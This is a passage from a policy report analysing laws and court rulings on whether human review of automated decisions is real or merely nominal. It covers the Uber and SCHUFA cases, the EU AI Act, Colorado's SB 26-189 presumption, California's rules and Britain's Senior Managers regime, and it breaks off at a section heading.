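A company can try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve the software's output. Suppose software recommends refusing 10,000 loans a year and staff cost €30 an hour. Reviewing each refusal for ten seconds costs about €830 a year, and reviewing each for ten minutes costs €50,000. If either review is enough to make the refusal a human decision, the company has little legal reason to pay for the longer one.

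For years, it was unclear whether both counted. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, an analysis that predates the main court rulings, notes that systems supplementing human judgment "appear to escape the prohibition". It also predicts that Article 22 will be little used in practice, because the equivalent rule in the EU's previous data protection law had been a "dead letter". Other countries copied the approach anyway. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green discusses 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 of which explicitly let people ask for human intervention afterwards.

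Europe's data protection authorities tried to close the gap with joint guidance. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that under this guidance, human involvement must be more than symbolic and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The guidance covers three of the five conditions of real oversight, but leaves out time and a reason to check.

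### Uber's two reviewers

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them that its decision was final. The drivers argued in an Amsterdam court that software had made the decision.

Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud. It applied dozens of rules to detect signs such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. A specialised team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

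In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that result for three of the four drivers. The judges asked what the employees had actually done, and Uber could show them very little. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) notes that Uber's privacy statement described these deactivations as automated decisions, and that its messages to drivers were very general. Uber said the team worked from Kraków, Poland, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before making a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

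According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. An interview can bring out facts that the software lacks, though it does not prove that the interviewer had an open mind. A driver might explain, for example, that a faulty app caused the cancellations.

Like Cigna, Uber said in its defence that qualified staff made the final decision. The American judge in the Cigna case ruled only on allegations, whereas the Amsterdam court made a finding on the evidence. The Amsterdam court also put the burden on Uber to show that the review was real, which was sensible because a driver in London cannot find out what happened in an office in Kraków. Colorado has addressed the same question of proof with a legal presumption.

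But the court also left companies a reason to appoint nominal reviewers. It ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the logic only when the decision is fully automated. A company that persuades a court that a human took part therefore avoids both the ban on fully automated decisions and the duty to explain the logic. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view of this right in 2020.

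Uber was slow to explain even the decisions on which it had lost in court. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber owed two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that brought the case, Uber had sent the drivers only more information about the human review.

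### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a different arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a person with a negative score, who asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

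The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had observed that scores play the decisive role in lending. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, an applicant might get no explanation, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say that it had not made the decision.

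*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this test can apply even when the loan officer has real power to approve the loan. The test therefore covers some reviewers who have authority but never use it. It also makes the company that built the score answerable, even though that company employs no reviewer.

The court did not specify how strong the reliance must be. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Staff at the first bank see only the score, while staff at the second study each applicant's income and debts and usually reach the same conclusion. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, but its refusal rate doesn't distinguish it from the second. A better test would compare applicants with similar finances but different scores. If the second bank treats them alike, the score has little influence on its decisions.

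### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation, the decision concerned:

- temporary deactivations for suspected fraud
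- temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings

The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber disagrees with the ruling and is appealing it, and that the company says people are involved in such decisions today.

The same money would employ 16,500 reviewers for a year at €50,000 each. A company that expects even a small chance of such a fine has a strong reason to put people into the process. But the authority penalised Uber for having no human reviewer, which is easier to prove than a reviewer's inattention, so a company could respond by hiring people who just click "approve".

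Hennis, who writes for a training company, suggests that a reviewer should disagree with the system "often enough to prove the route is real". Companies should not turn this into a quota, because a reviewer with an accurate tool might have to reject correct outputs to meet it.

Uber makes some decisions too quickly for a person to review them. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is bringing a collective claim for drivers in seven countries, and alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting their pay and assigning rides automatically. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, cites a preliminary estimate by economists it hired that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year.

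Even if the allegations are right, having a person approve each ride offer would be a poor remedy, because the reviewer would have only seconds to decide while the passenger waits. Drivers would probably gain more from a way to challenge a month's pay and limits on the data Uber can use.

A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, deals with platform workers directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override them. They are also protected from dismissal or discipline for doing that job.

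The directive comes closer than Article 22 to covering all five conditions of real oversight. "Enough staff" should mean enough time for each case, and the protection from dismissal removes one reason for reviewers to defer to the software. But the directive doesn't give them a reason to look for errors. Enforcement is also uncertain, and ADCU warned in 2023 that the directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments took enforcement seriously.

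### Admitting that a decision is automated

Another way to discourage nominal reviewers is to make it easier for companies to automate decisions openly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 along these lines. The new text would list when a company may make a solely automated decision, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to one. The exception for contracts would apply even if a human could have made the same decision.

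This would weaken the ban, but people affected by a decision might not always be worse off. A lender that admits a decision was automated has to offer a human hearing to anyone who objects, but may offer nothing if it pretends a clerk decided.

The UK has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

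Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

In guidance on AI written under the earlier law, the UK's information regulator said it expected reviewers to weigh the recommendation, look at all the available input data and consider other factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the system. Like the European guidance, this describes a good reviewer but does not specify how many cases an employer should give one.

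*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that British companies still have an incentive to include a human, because this may exempt them from the safeguards for automated decisions. It examines systems that warn a reviewer only when the AI is uncertain. Suppose a lender's AI marks 1,000 of 10,000 applications as uncertain. Staff may study those carefully and accept the AI's output on the other 9,000 with little review. That could be a sensible use of their time, but it would be wrong to call all 10,000 human decisions. The lender could treat the 9,000 as automated and offer those applicants the safeguards.

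*Unequal Uncertainty* also recommends keeping logs of how uncertain the AI was, whether the reviewer got a warning, and whether the reviewer agreed and why. These logs would help a regulator tell the two groups apart, although a reviewer in a hurry can paste the same reason into every record.

### The duty to inquire

British officials also have an older duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it, whether or not a computer is involved. Lord Diplock described this duty in a 1976 ruling by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The education secretary had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan to end selection at its grammar schools, and the court ruled against the minister.

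The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the Tameside duty to local councils that use AI. A council that cannot explain where the key data came from, or how good it was, may struggle to defend its decision. The duty applies whether or not the decision was "solely" automated, so an official who plainly made the decision may still have acted unlawfully by failing to look into it.

Courts normally let officials decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries sufficient. They may expect more when someone's liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants. An official who made such a decision by accepting a computer's recommendation without opening the file would be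 taking a considerable legal risk.

The duty might also cover facts about the tool. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* reviews the legal grounds for requiring public bodies to collect systemic information, which could include how often officials override a tool and whether they are right to do so. In a case under a related equality duty, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police should have checked whether its facial recognition software was biased. Officers looked at each match before acting on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software.

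A person who wins such a challenge usually gets a fresh decision, not compensation, and the official may decide the same way again. The duty applies only to public bodies, so it would not help an Uber driver.

### The AI Act's overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to plan for human oversight before anyone complains. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Commission estimated to be 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market. They include AI for hiring and dismissing workers, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum claims. They also include police tools that estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Spain's VioGén is meant to do this, but its scoring method may be too simple to count as AI under the Act.

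These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. According to *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026), most global companies now have until December 2027. The Commission's proposal for the delay set a date of August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table compares these duties with the five conditions of real oversight.

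| Condition | What the provider must do | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Let overseers understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Monitor the system using the provider's instructions |
| Competence | Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | Choose competent people and train them |
| Authority | Let overseers reject or reverse an output and stop the system | Give overseers the necessary authority |
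| Time | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit, though "support" could include it |
| A reason to check | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit |

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the second person adds little if both simply trust the computer's confidence score.

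Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the division of duties between providers and deployers does not match the causes of automation bias. Only providers have an explicit duty to address it. They can improve the screen and put warnings in the instructions, but they do not control the reviewer's workload, training or working environment. Deployers control those, but Article 26, which sets out their duties, does not mention automation bias.

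The provider's duty is also weak, because it concerns awareness of automation bias. A provider might do no more than add a paragraph to the manual. A reviewer who has 72 seconds for each file can understand this bias and still have no time to look for contrary evidence.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, warnings that have no effect are not enough, and deployers should have to address the causes of automation bias that are within their control. This reading is plausible, but a deployer facing a fine could fairly reply that lawmakers could have addressed automation bias in Article 26 and did not.

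They also warn that a provider that fears punishment for automation bias could design a system that encourages reviewers to reject too many outputs. Those errors would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

For a large company, the fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Proving a breach will be difficult. One bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because careful people make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check what a company told its reviewers and how long each decision took.

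Experts may also disagree about whether the reviewer made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an AI that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's fairness standard of 80 per cent. A reviewer who accepts the list may have trusted the AI too much, or may have judged the choices fair. Inviting one more woman would have made the two rates equal, so it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

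For this reason, Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Experiments on each oversight arrangement, much like those Green proposes for public bodies, could provide the best evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost of such experiments on every high-risk system. A cheaper rule might require them only where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

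Providers can also argue that their system is not high-risk because it only supports a human decision. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, and providers assess this themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier object that reviewers may also rely too heavily on systems that only support a decision. A listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, however.

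Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with Article 22. A bank could train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and give them authority to disagree. If they still draw strongly on a credit score, the score may count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling. The AI Act also gives many people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system has contributed to a significant decision, even if a human made the decision. This partly fills the gap that Metikoš identified in the GDPR.

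### Who pays the victim

Regulators' fines do not compensate the person who lost a job or suffered an injury. That person usually has to rely on one of three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for using the data | A breach that caused damage | Does not cover harm without a GDPR breach |
| Product liability | Usually the manufacturer | A defect that caused damage, but not carelessness | Does not cover a refused loan or a lost job |
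| National fault rules | The careless person or company, and often an employer | Carelessness that caused damage | The victim may not know what happened inside the company |

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury or damage to property, or that destroy or corrupt data not used for professional purposes. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. The company can still rebut this presumption with evidence.

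Suppose a defective AI misses a tumour and a rushed radiologist signs the report. The patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, because a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital. Adding a human reviewer therefore protects the manufacturer less than it would under a purely fault-based system. But the manufacturer could still argue that the AI was not defective, because its instructions told radiologists to check every scan.

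A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims based on fault. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

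The withdrawal may matter less for accountability placeholders than it first appears. In the introduction to its proposal, the Commission explained that the directive did not need to cover harm from a human decision when AI had only given advice, because a victim could trace the harm to the human in the usual way. That reasoning works badly when a signer accepts the advice in ten seconds, since the signature hides how much the software contributed.

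### Control behind the signature

Without the directive, claims based on fault depend on national law. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar in the Dominican Republic, compares Spain and France in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). Silva Urdaneta argues that a court should ask whether the person who signed could control the process and whether they actually did. The paper proposes four conditions of effective control:

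- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

These largely match the conditions used in this report. The list omits time, but a reviewer with seven seconds per case has no real possibility of contradicting the system. An employee whose manager punishes disagreement might not have one either. In Silva Urdaneta's scheme, records of what the reviewer saw and did are evidence of whether the reviewer met the four conditions, not a fifth condition.

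Even if these conditions were not met, the victim would have to show that poor oversight caused the harm before anyone could be held liable. If the signer lacked control, the court would have to identify who controlled the factors that mattered, such as the software's design or the reviewer's workload, rather than automatically holding the deployer or provider liable. Silva Urdaneta would let courts use Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act to judge what reasonable care required, without treating every breach as proof of liability.

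Causation is a serious obstacle because a victim can seldom prove that a better review would have caught the error. French and Spanish courts can sometimes compensate the victim for the lost chance of avoiding the harm instead. If an error does €20,000 of harm and a proper check would have had a 70 per cent chance of catching it, the lost chance is worth €14,000. But the employer may have allowed so little time that even a diligent reviewer would have had only a 5 per cent chance. If the reviewer then did not look at all, €13,000 of the loss is due to the employer's schedule and €1,000 to the reviewer.

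The two countries also treat employers differently. A French employer is generally liable for harm an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer was careful. Since a ruling by France's highest civil court in 2000, an employee who stays within their assigned task usually does not have to pay the victim personally. Under the Spanish civil code, an employer can avoid liability by proving that it took proper care, although courts rarely accept this defence. A Spanish employer therefore has a reason to keep records of its training and oversight policies. The victim's lawyer should also ask for workload records, because a company with an excellent policy may still give its reviewers only ten seconds per file.

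## Colorado's rules on proving human review

Rejected job applicants struggle to prove that nobody read their applications because they cannot see the employer's workload records. Colorado has shifted this burden to the employer. From 1 January 2027, if a hiring manager saw an AI system's score for a candidate while deciding, the state will presume that the score influenced the decision unless the employer produces evidence that it did not (a "rebuttable presumption").

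The presumption comes from rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026 under a new state law, SB 26-189.

### Which decisions the law covers

SB 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaces an AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 but never put into effect. The 2024 law would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use high-risk AI, and required annual impact assessments. The legislature dropped both after critics said they would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes the new law as narrower and centred on disclosure.

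The new Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about someone in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options. The Act does not cover clerical uses.

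The adopted rules extend the term "financial services" to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Jeffrey Stephan's employer serviced loans, but the Act would not cover his signing routine because it involved no automated score or recommendation.

The Act would probably also not cover some of the other decisions discussed earlier. Most of it does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and these include health insurers such as Cigna. Uber drivers would face two obstacles to relying on the Act. It covers decisions about work only if the job creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology.

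### The hiring manager who saw the score

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted rules at length. Under these rules, the presumption arises when a tool produces an output about a person, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process".

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it if the manager can provide evidence of the review. If the manager hires whoever the tool ranked first without considering any other information, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

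The evidence can include:

- an independent review of substantial information other than the tool's output
- the time reasonably necessary for that review
- the authority to carry it out
- expertise in the subject
- a decision that was not consistent with the output

The first four items closely match four of the five conditions of real oversight. The mention of time is especially useful because the EU's AI Act leaves it out. An employer that gives a recruiter 72 seconds per application would struggle to show that this was enough time for an independent review.

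Many employers may have no evidence. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision. Companies only tracked how fast recruiters worked.

Long ranked lists create another problem for employers. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and the manager carefully interviews the top 20. The employer has good evidence of human review for those 20, but none for the other 980, whom the manager never considered because the tool ranked them lower. The tool almost certainly had a material influence on those 980 rejections.

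The presumption also gives employers a reason to hide the score until the manager has made a final decision, so that nobody reviews it before or during the decision. Hiding the score would also prevent it from swaying the manager, unless the tool had already chosen which candidates the manager saw.

### What the presumption decides

The presumption bears only on whether the Act applies to a decision. An employer that cannot rebut it has not necessarily done anything wrong. Its manager can keep picking the top name from the list, as long as the employer tells applicants that it uses the tool and gives rejected candidates the required information and rights.

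The Act therefore does not ban accountability placeholders, but it makes it harder for an employer to tell a rejected candidate that a manager made the decision, because the employer must explain the tool's role.

Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, not the presumption, determine whether anyone discriminated. Under those laws, a court can hold the employer, the tool's developer or both liable. The Act requires the court to divide liability according to each company's share of the fault. It also generally voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other company, so a software supplier generally cannot use an indemnity to pass that cost to its customers.

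An employer may find it less work to accept that the Act applies than to review every application. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs. Spending ten minutes on each application would take 167 hours. If the tool sorts them instead and 3 per cent of the 990 rejected candidates ask for a human review, the employer would have about 30 reviews to do, which would take 20 hours at 40 minutes each.

This could be a reasonable result, because the employer would be open about the automation and spend its time on people who complain. But it works only if those people learn enough to recognise a mistake and the employer takes the second look seriously.

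### Review on request

A person who receives an adverse decision that a covered tool materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review". The Act sets out who can do the review and how. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- be trained for the task
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- understand the tool's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output
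- not default to that output

The Act sets the first deadline below, and Staney reports the others from the adopted rules.

| What the employer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell a rejected candidate what role the tool played and what rights they have | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
| Complete the human review | 45 days |

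The candidate can also correct false facts, such as a wrong employment date, but not the score itself. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, an early draft of the rules from August, would have barred companies from simply blaming a rejection on their "internal standards or policies." A company that had relied on a risk score would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it.

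According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft also required that, where feasible, the reviewer be independent of the person who made the first decision and not be that person's subordinate. This precaution is sensible because a junior recruiter has a reason not to overrule the boss.

Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. The ban should stop a company from running the same tool again and having an employee confirm the result. It also keeps a second score from swaying the reviewer. But it may exclude an AI that checks better than a person, as Anthropic's auto mode did in the test where human testers approved most of the dangerous commands. A company could still use a separate AI to audit its decisions for patterns of error, as long as that AI isn't involved in an individual's review.

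The largest gap is that a company must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can refuse. This exception protects a small employer from running hundreds of reviews for one vacancy. A large employer might make the same argument, although it chose to attract thousands of applications and bought a tool to reject most of them.

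### Objections from both sides

Business groups and consumer groups both objected to the drafts. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued that the October draft confused correlation with causation. The draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption would also apply to a trained reviewer who reached the same answer independently. Crenshaw thought this would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to have people review decisions.

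Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little. Suppose half of all managers accept whatever the tool recommends, and the other half decide independently but agree with it 85 per cent of the time. If a manager agrees with the tool in one case, the chance that they accept whatever it recommends rises only from 50 to 54 per cent.

A presumption can be fair even when the presumed fact is far from certain, because it also determines who has to produce the evidence. The employer, unlike the applicant, knows how long the manager spent on the decision and what the manager read. Employers also still have a reason to conduct real reviews, because an employer that can document one is exempt from the Act's other duties for that decision.

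The adopted trigger, as Staney quotes it, does not mention agreement between the decision and the output. Departing from the output is now one way to rebut the presumption. The change avoids the weak inference that Crenshaw criticised, but it also broadens the presumption, which now arises as soon as the manager sees the score.

Lenders wanted to be able to rebut the presumption without having a person analyze individual cases. AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, pointed out that a fixed rule, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, often determines the result. If the lender would have refused the applicant under that rule anyway, the AI score made no difference. The October draft accepted consistently applied cut-offs as evidence to rebut the presumption.

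That makes sense for a bankruptcy rule, but AFSA also wanted to include minimum credit scores. Credit scores are produced by statistical models, so a lender that refuses everyone below 620 has let an automated score determine the outcome, even if it wrote the cut-off down beforehand. Under the European ruling on SCHUFA, producing such a score can count as making the decision.

Consumer advocates thought the draft rules were too weak. In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the drafts a positive step but said companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. The exception for reviews that are not commercially reasonable is open to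 that criticism.

### Could a company manufacture the evidence?

An employer could try to make its human review look independent by telling recruiters to disagree with the tool occasionally. Recruiters who disagreed at random would mostly overrule good recommendations, like the random reviewer in the earlier example of override rates, but the employer would have some disagreements to show the attorney general.

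The rules make this tactic less useful if "a decision that was not consistent" with the output refers to the decision in dispute. A manager who rejects a candidate despite a high score has some evidence that the score did not decide that case, but disagreeing with other candidates' scores is little evidence about it. If officials instead accept a general record of disagreement, employers will have a reason to create such a record.

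The other kinds of evidence can also be faked. A recruiter can leave an application open over lunch to create a record of a long review, or ask a chatbot to write interview notes. A job description can give a recruiter the authority to disagree even if their manager punishes them for doing so.

Some records are much harder to invent. A manager could enter a grade for each work sample before the software reveals the AI score, and the software could record when each happened. Notes are more convincing if they contain facts the tool did not have, such as a candidate's answer to an interview question. In a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked Colorado for records of what reviewers actually considered.

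Investigators could also check whether the records are plausible. If a recruiter claims to have spent ten minutes on each of 100 applications in one day, that is more than 16 hours of work. They could then compare similar candidates with different scores. If recruiters nearly always reject the one with the lower score, their notes about independent judgment deserve some scepticism.

### California's version

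California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a person must meet three conditions for their involvement to count. The table compares these conditions with Colorado's two tests.

| Condition | Colorado: rebutting the presumption | Colorado: review on request | California: human involvement |
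|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Independently reviews other substantial information | Considers relevant primary evidence and understands the tool's main factors | Analyses the output and any other relevant information |
| Time | Had the time reasonably necessary | Nothing explicit in the Act | Nothing explicit |
| Competence | Has expertise in the subject | Has training | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
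| Authority | Can conduct their own review | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Can make or change the decision |
| A reason to check | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit |

In California, a manager who interviews every candidate would probably count as human involvement, but one who picks the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else would not. The difference between California and Colorado is clearer when a recruiter rejects a candidate after glancing at the score and CV for ten seconds. The employer could argue in California that the recruiter had analysed both documents, but in Colorado it would also need evidence that ten seconds was enough.

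Littler, a law firm that represents employers, notes that companies can keep a tool outside California's regulations by ensuring adequate human involvement. It adds that this may be impractical when a tool ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. An employer in that position has a reason to describe a very quick look as analysis.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that Colorado's definitions were broader than California's. Colorado's rules also have no minimum company size and cover non-profits. California's regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

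California gives people stronger rights in one respect. A covered business must generally let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Exceptions include some hiring tools that assess ability to do the job and do not discriminate unlawfully. A person who opts out can avoid the tool, while Colorado offers a review only after something has gone wrong.

### Who will check

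Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new Act. A rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination under existing law, but not over the employer's failure to provide a human review. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 extra full-time staff. Although the Act will be in force for only half of that year, that is very little money for a law that covers hiring, lending and housing statewide.

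Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. If a court treated each of 990 rejected applicants as a separate violation, the maximum would be $19.8 million. But until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company usually gets 60 days to fix it before facing a lawsuit. The attorney general can sue without giving the company that time if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, which should make faking evidence riskier than failing to keep records.

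Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber wanted a binding delay of at least 12 months instead. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many lawsuits the office has filed and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation.

A court order currently prevents any enforcement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the attorney general agreed to a pause on 27 April, before the legislature replaced that law. Staney wrote on 3 December that the pause was still in place and would last until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general had adopted the new rules, but they were not yet final.

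The Act still applies to decisions made from 1 January, and companies must keep records for at least three years. An employer that waits for the judge's ruling before recording how its managers decide may have to reconstruct months of decisions from memory.

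## Named senior managers in British finance

Colorado's presumption concerns whether a person really reviewed one decision. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime instead requires a bank to name the executive responsible for each important part of its business. If that part breaks the rules and the executive did too little to prevent it, a regulator can punish them personally. The regime is meant to place liability on someone who can change how the work is done, a power that Jeffrey Stephan and Poland's job-centre clerks mostly lacked.

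### Why Parliament created it

Before the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators already approved senior bankers individually. But they could punish a banker only for breaching principles that applied to that person directly, or for being "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach (CMS Law-Now, *Senior Managers and Certification Regime extension to all FS sectors*, 2015). An executive who knew little was therefore safer from punishment than one who asked questions. By 2013, the regulator had fined only one former executive of HBOS, a bank that nearly collapsed in the crisis. That year, a parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that top bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

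The regime began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. Banks also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that every important activity has a manager responsible for it.

Two regulators enforce the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. To punish a manager under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator must show that:

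- the firm broke a rule
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in their position "could reasonably be expected to take" to avoid the breach

The last test depends on the job. A reasonable head of mortgages at a large bank would want to know why complaints had tripled, but nobody expects them to read every application.

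### Who has to prove it

A 2013 Act first put the burden of proof on senior managers, who would have been liable if their area broke the rules unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. According to *A change of heart* (Venkata, 2016), the parliamentary commission had strongly recommended this, and the government and both regulators supported it.

In October 2015 the Treasury decided to drop the rule, which never took effect. The duty of responsibility, which puts the burden of proof on the regulator, replaced it in May 2016, two months after the regime began (A&O Shearman's *UK Senior Manager Misconduct Provisions Come Into Force* (2016)).

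Opponents of the original rule called it "guilty until proven innocent" and feared that it would drive talented bankers out of London (City AM's *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers*). The Treasury was also about to extend the regime to all authorised financial firms, many of them tiny. Critics of the reversal said the government had forgotten the crisis and should at least have tried the rule for a few years (Mondaq's *Relief For Senior Managers?*).

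The case for shifting the burden of proof is weaker here than in Colorado, because the FCA can demand a bank's documents and question its staff. But outsiders still find it hard to prove what a reasonable executive would have done inside a company of thousands. The original rule would probably have led managers to keep better records, but some would have spent more time documenting precautions than taking them.

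### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

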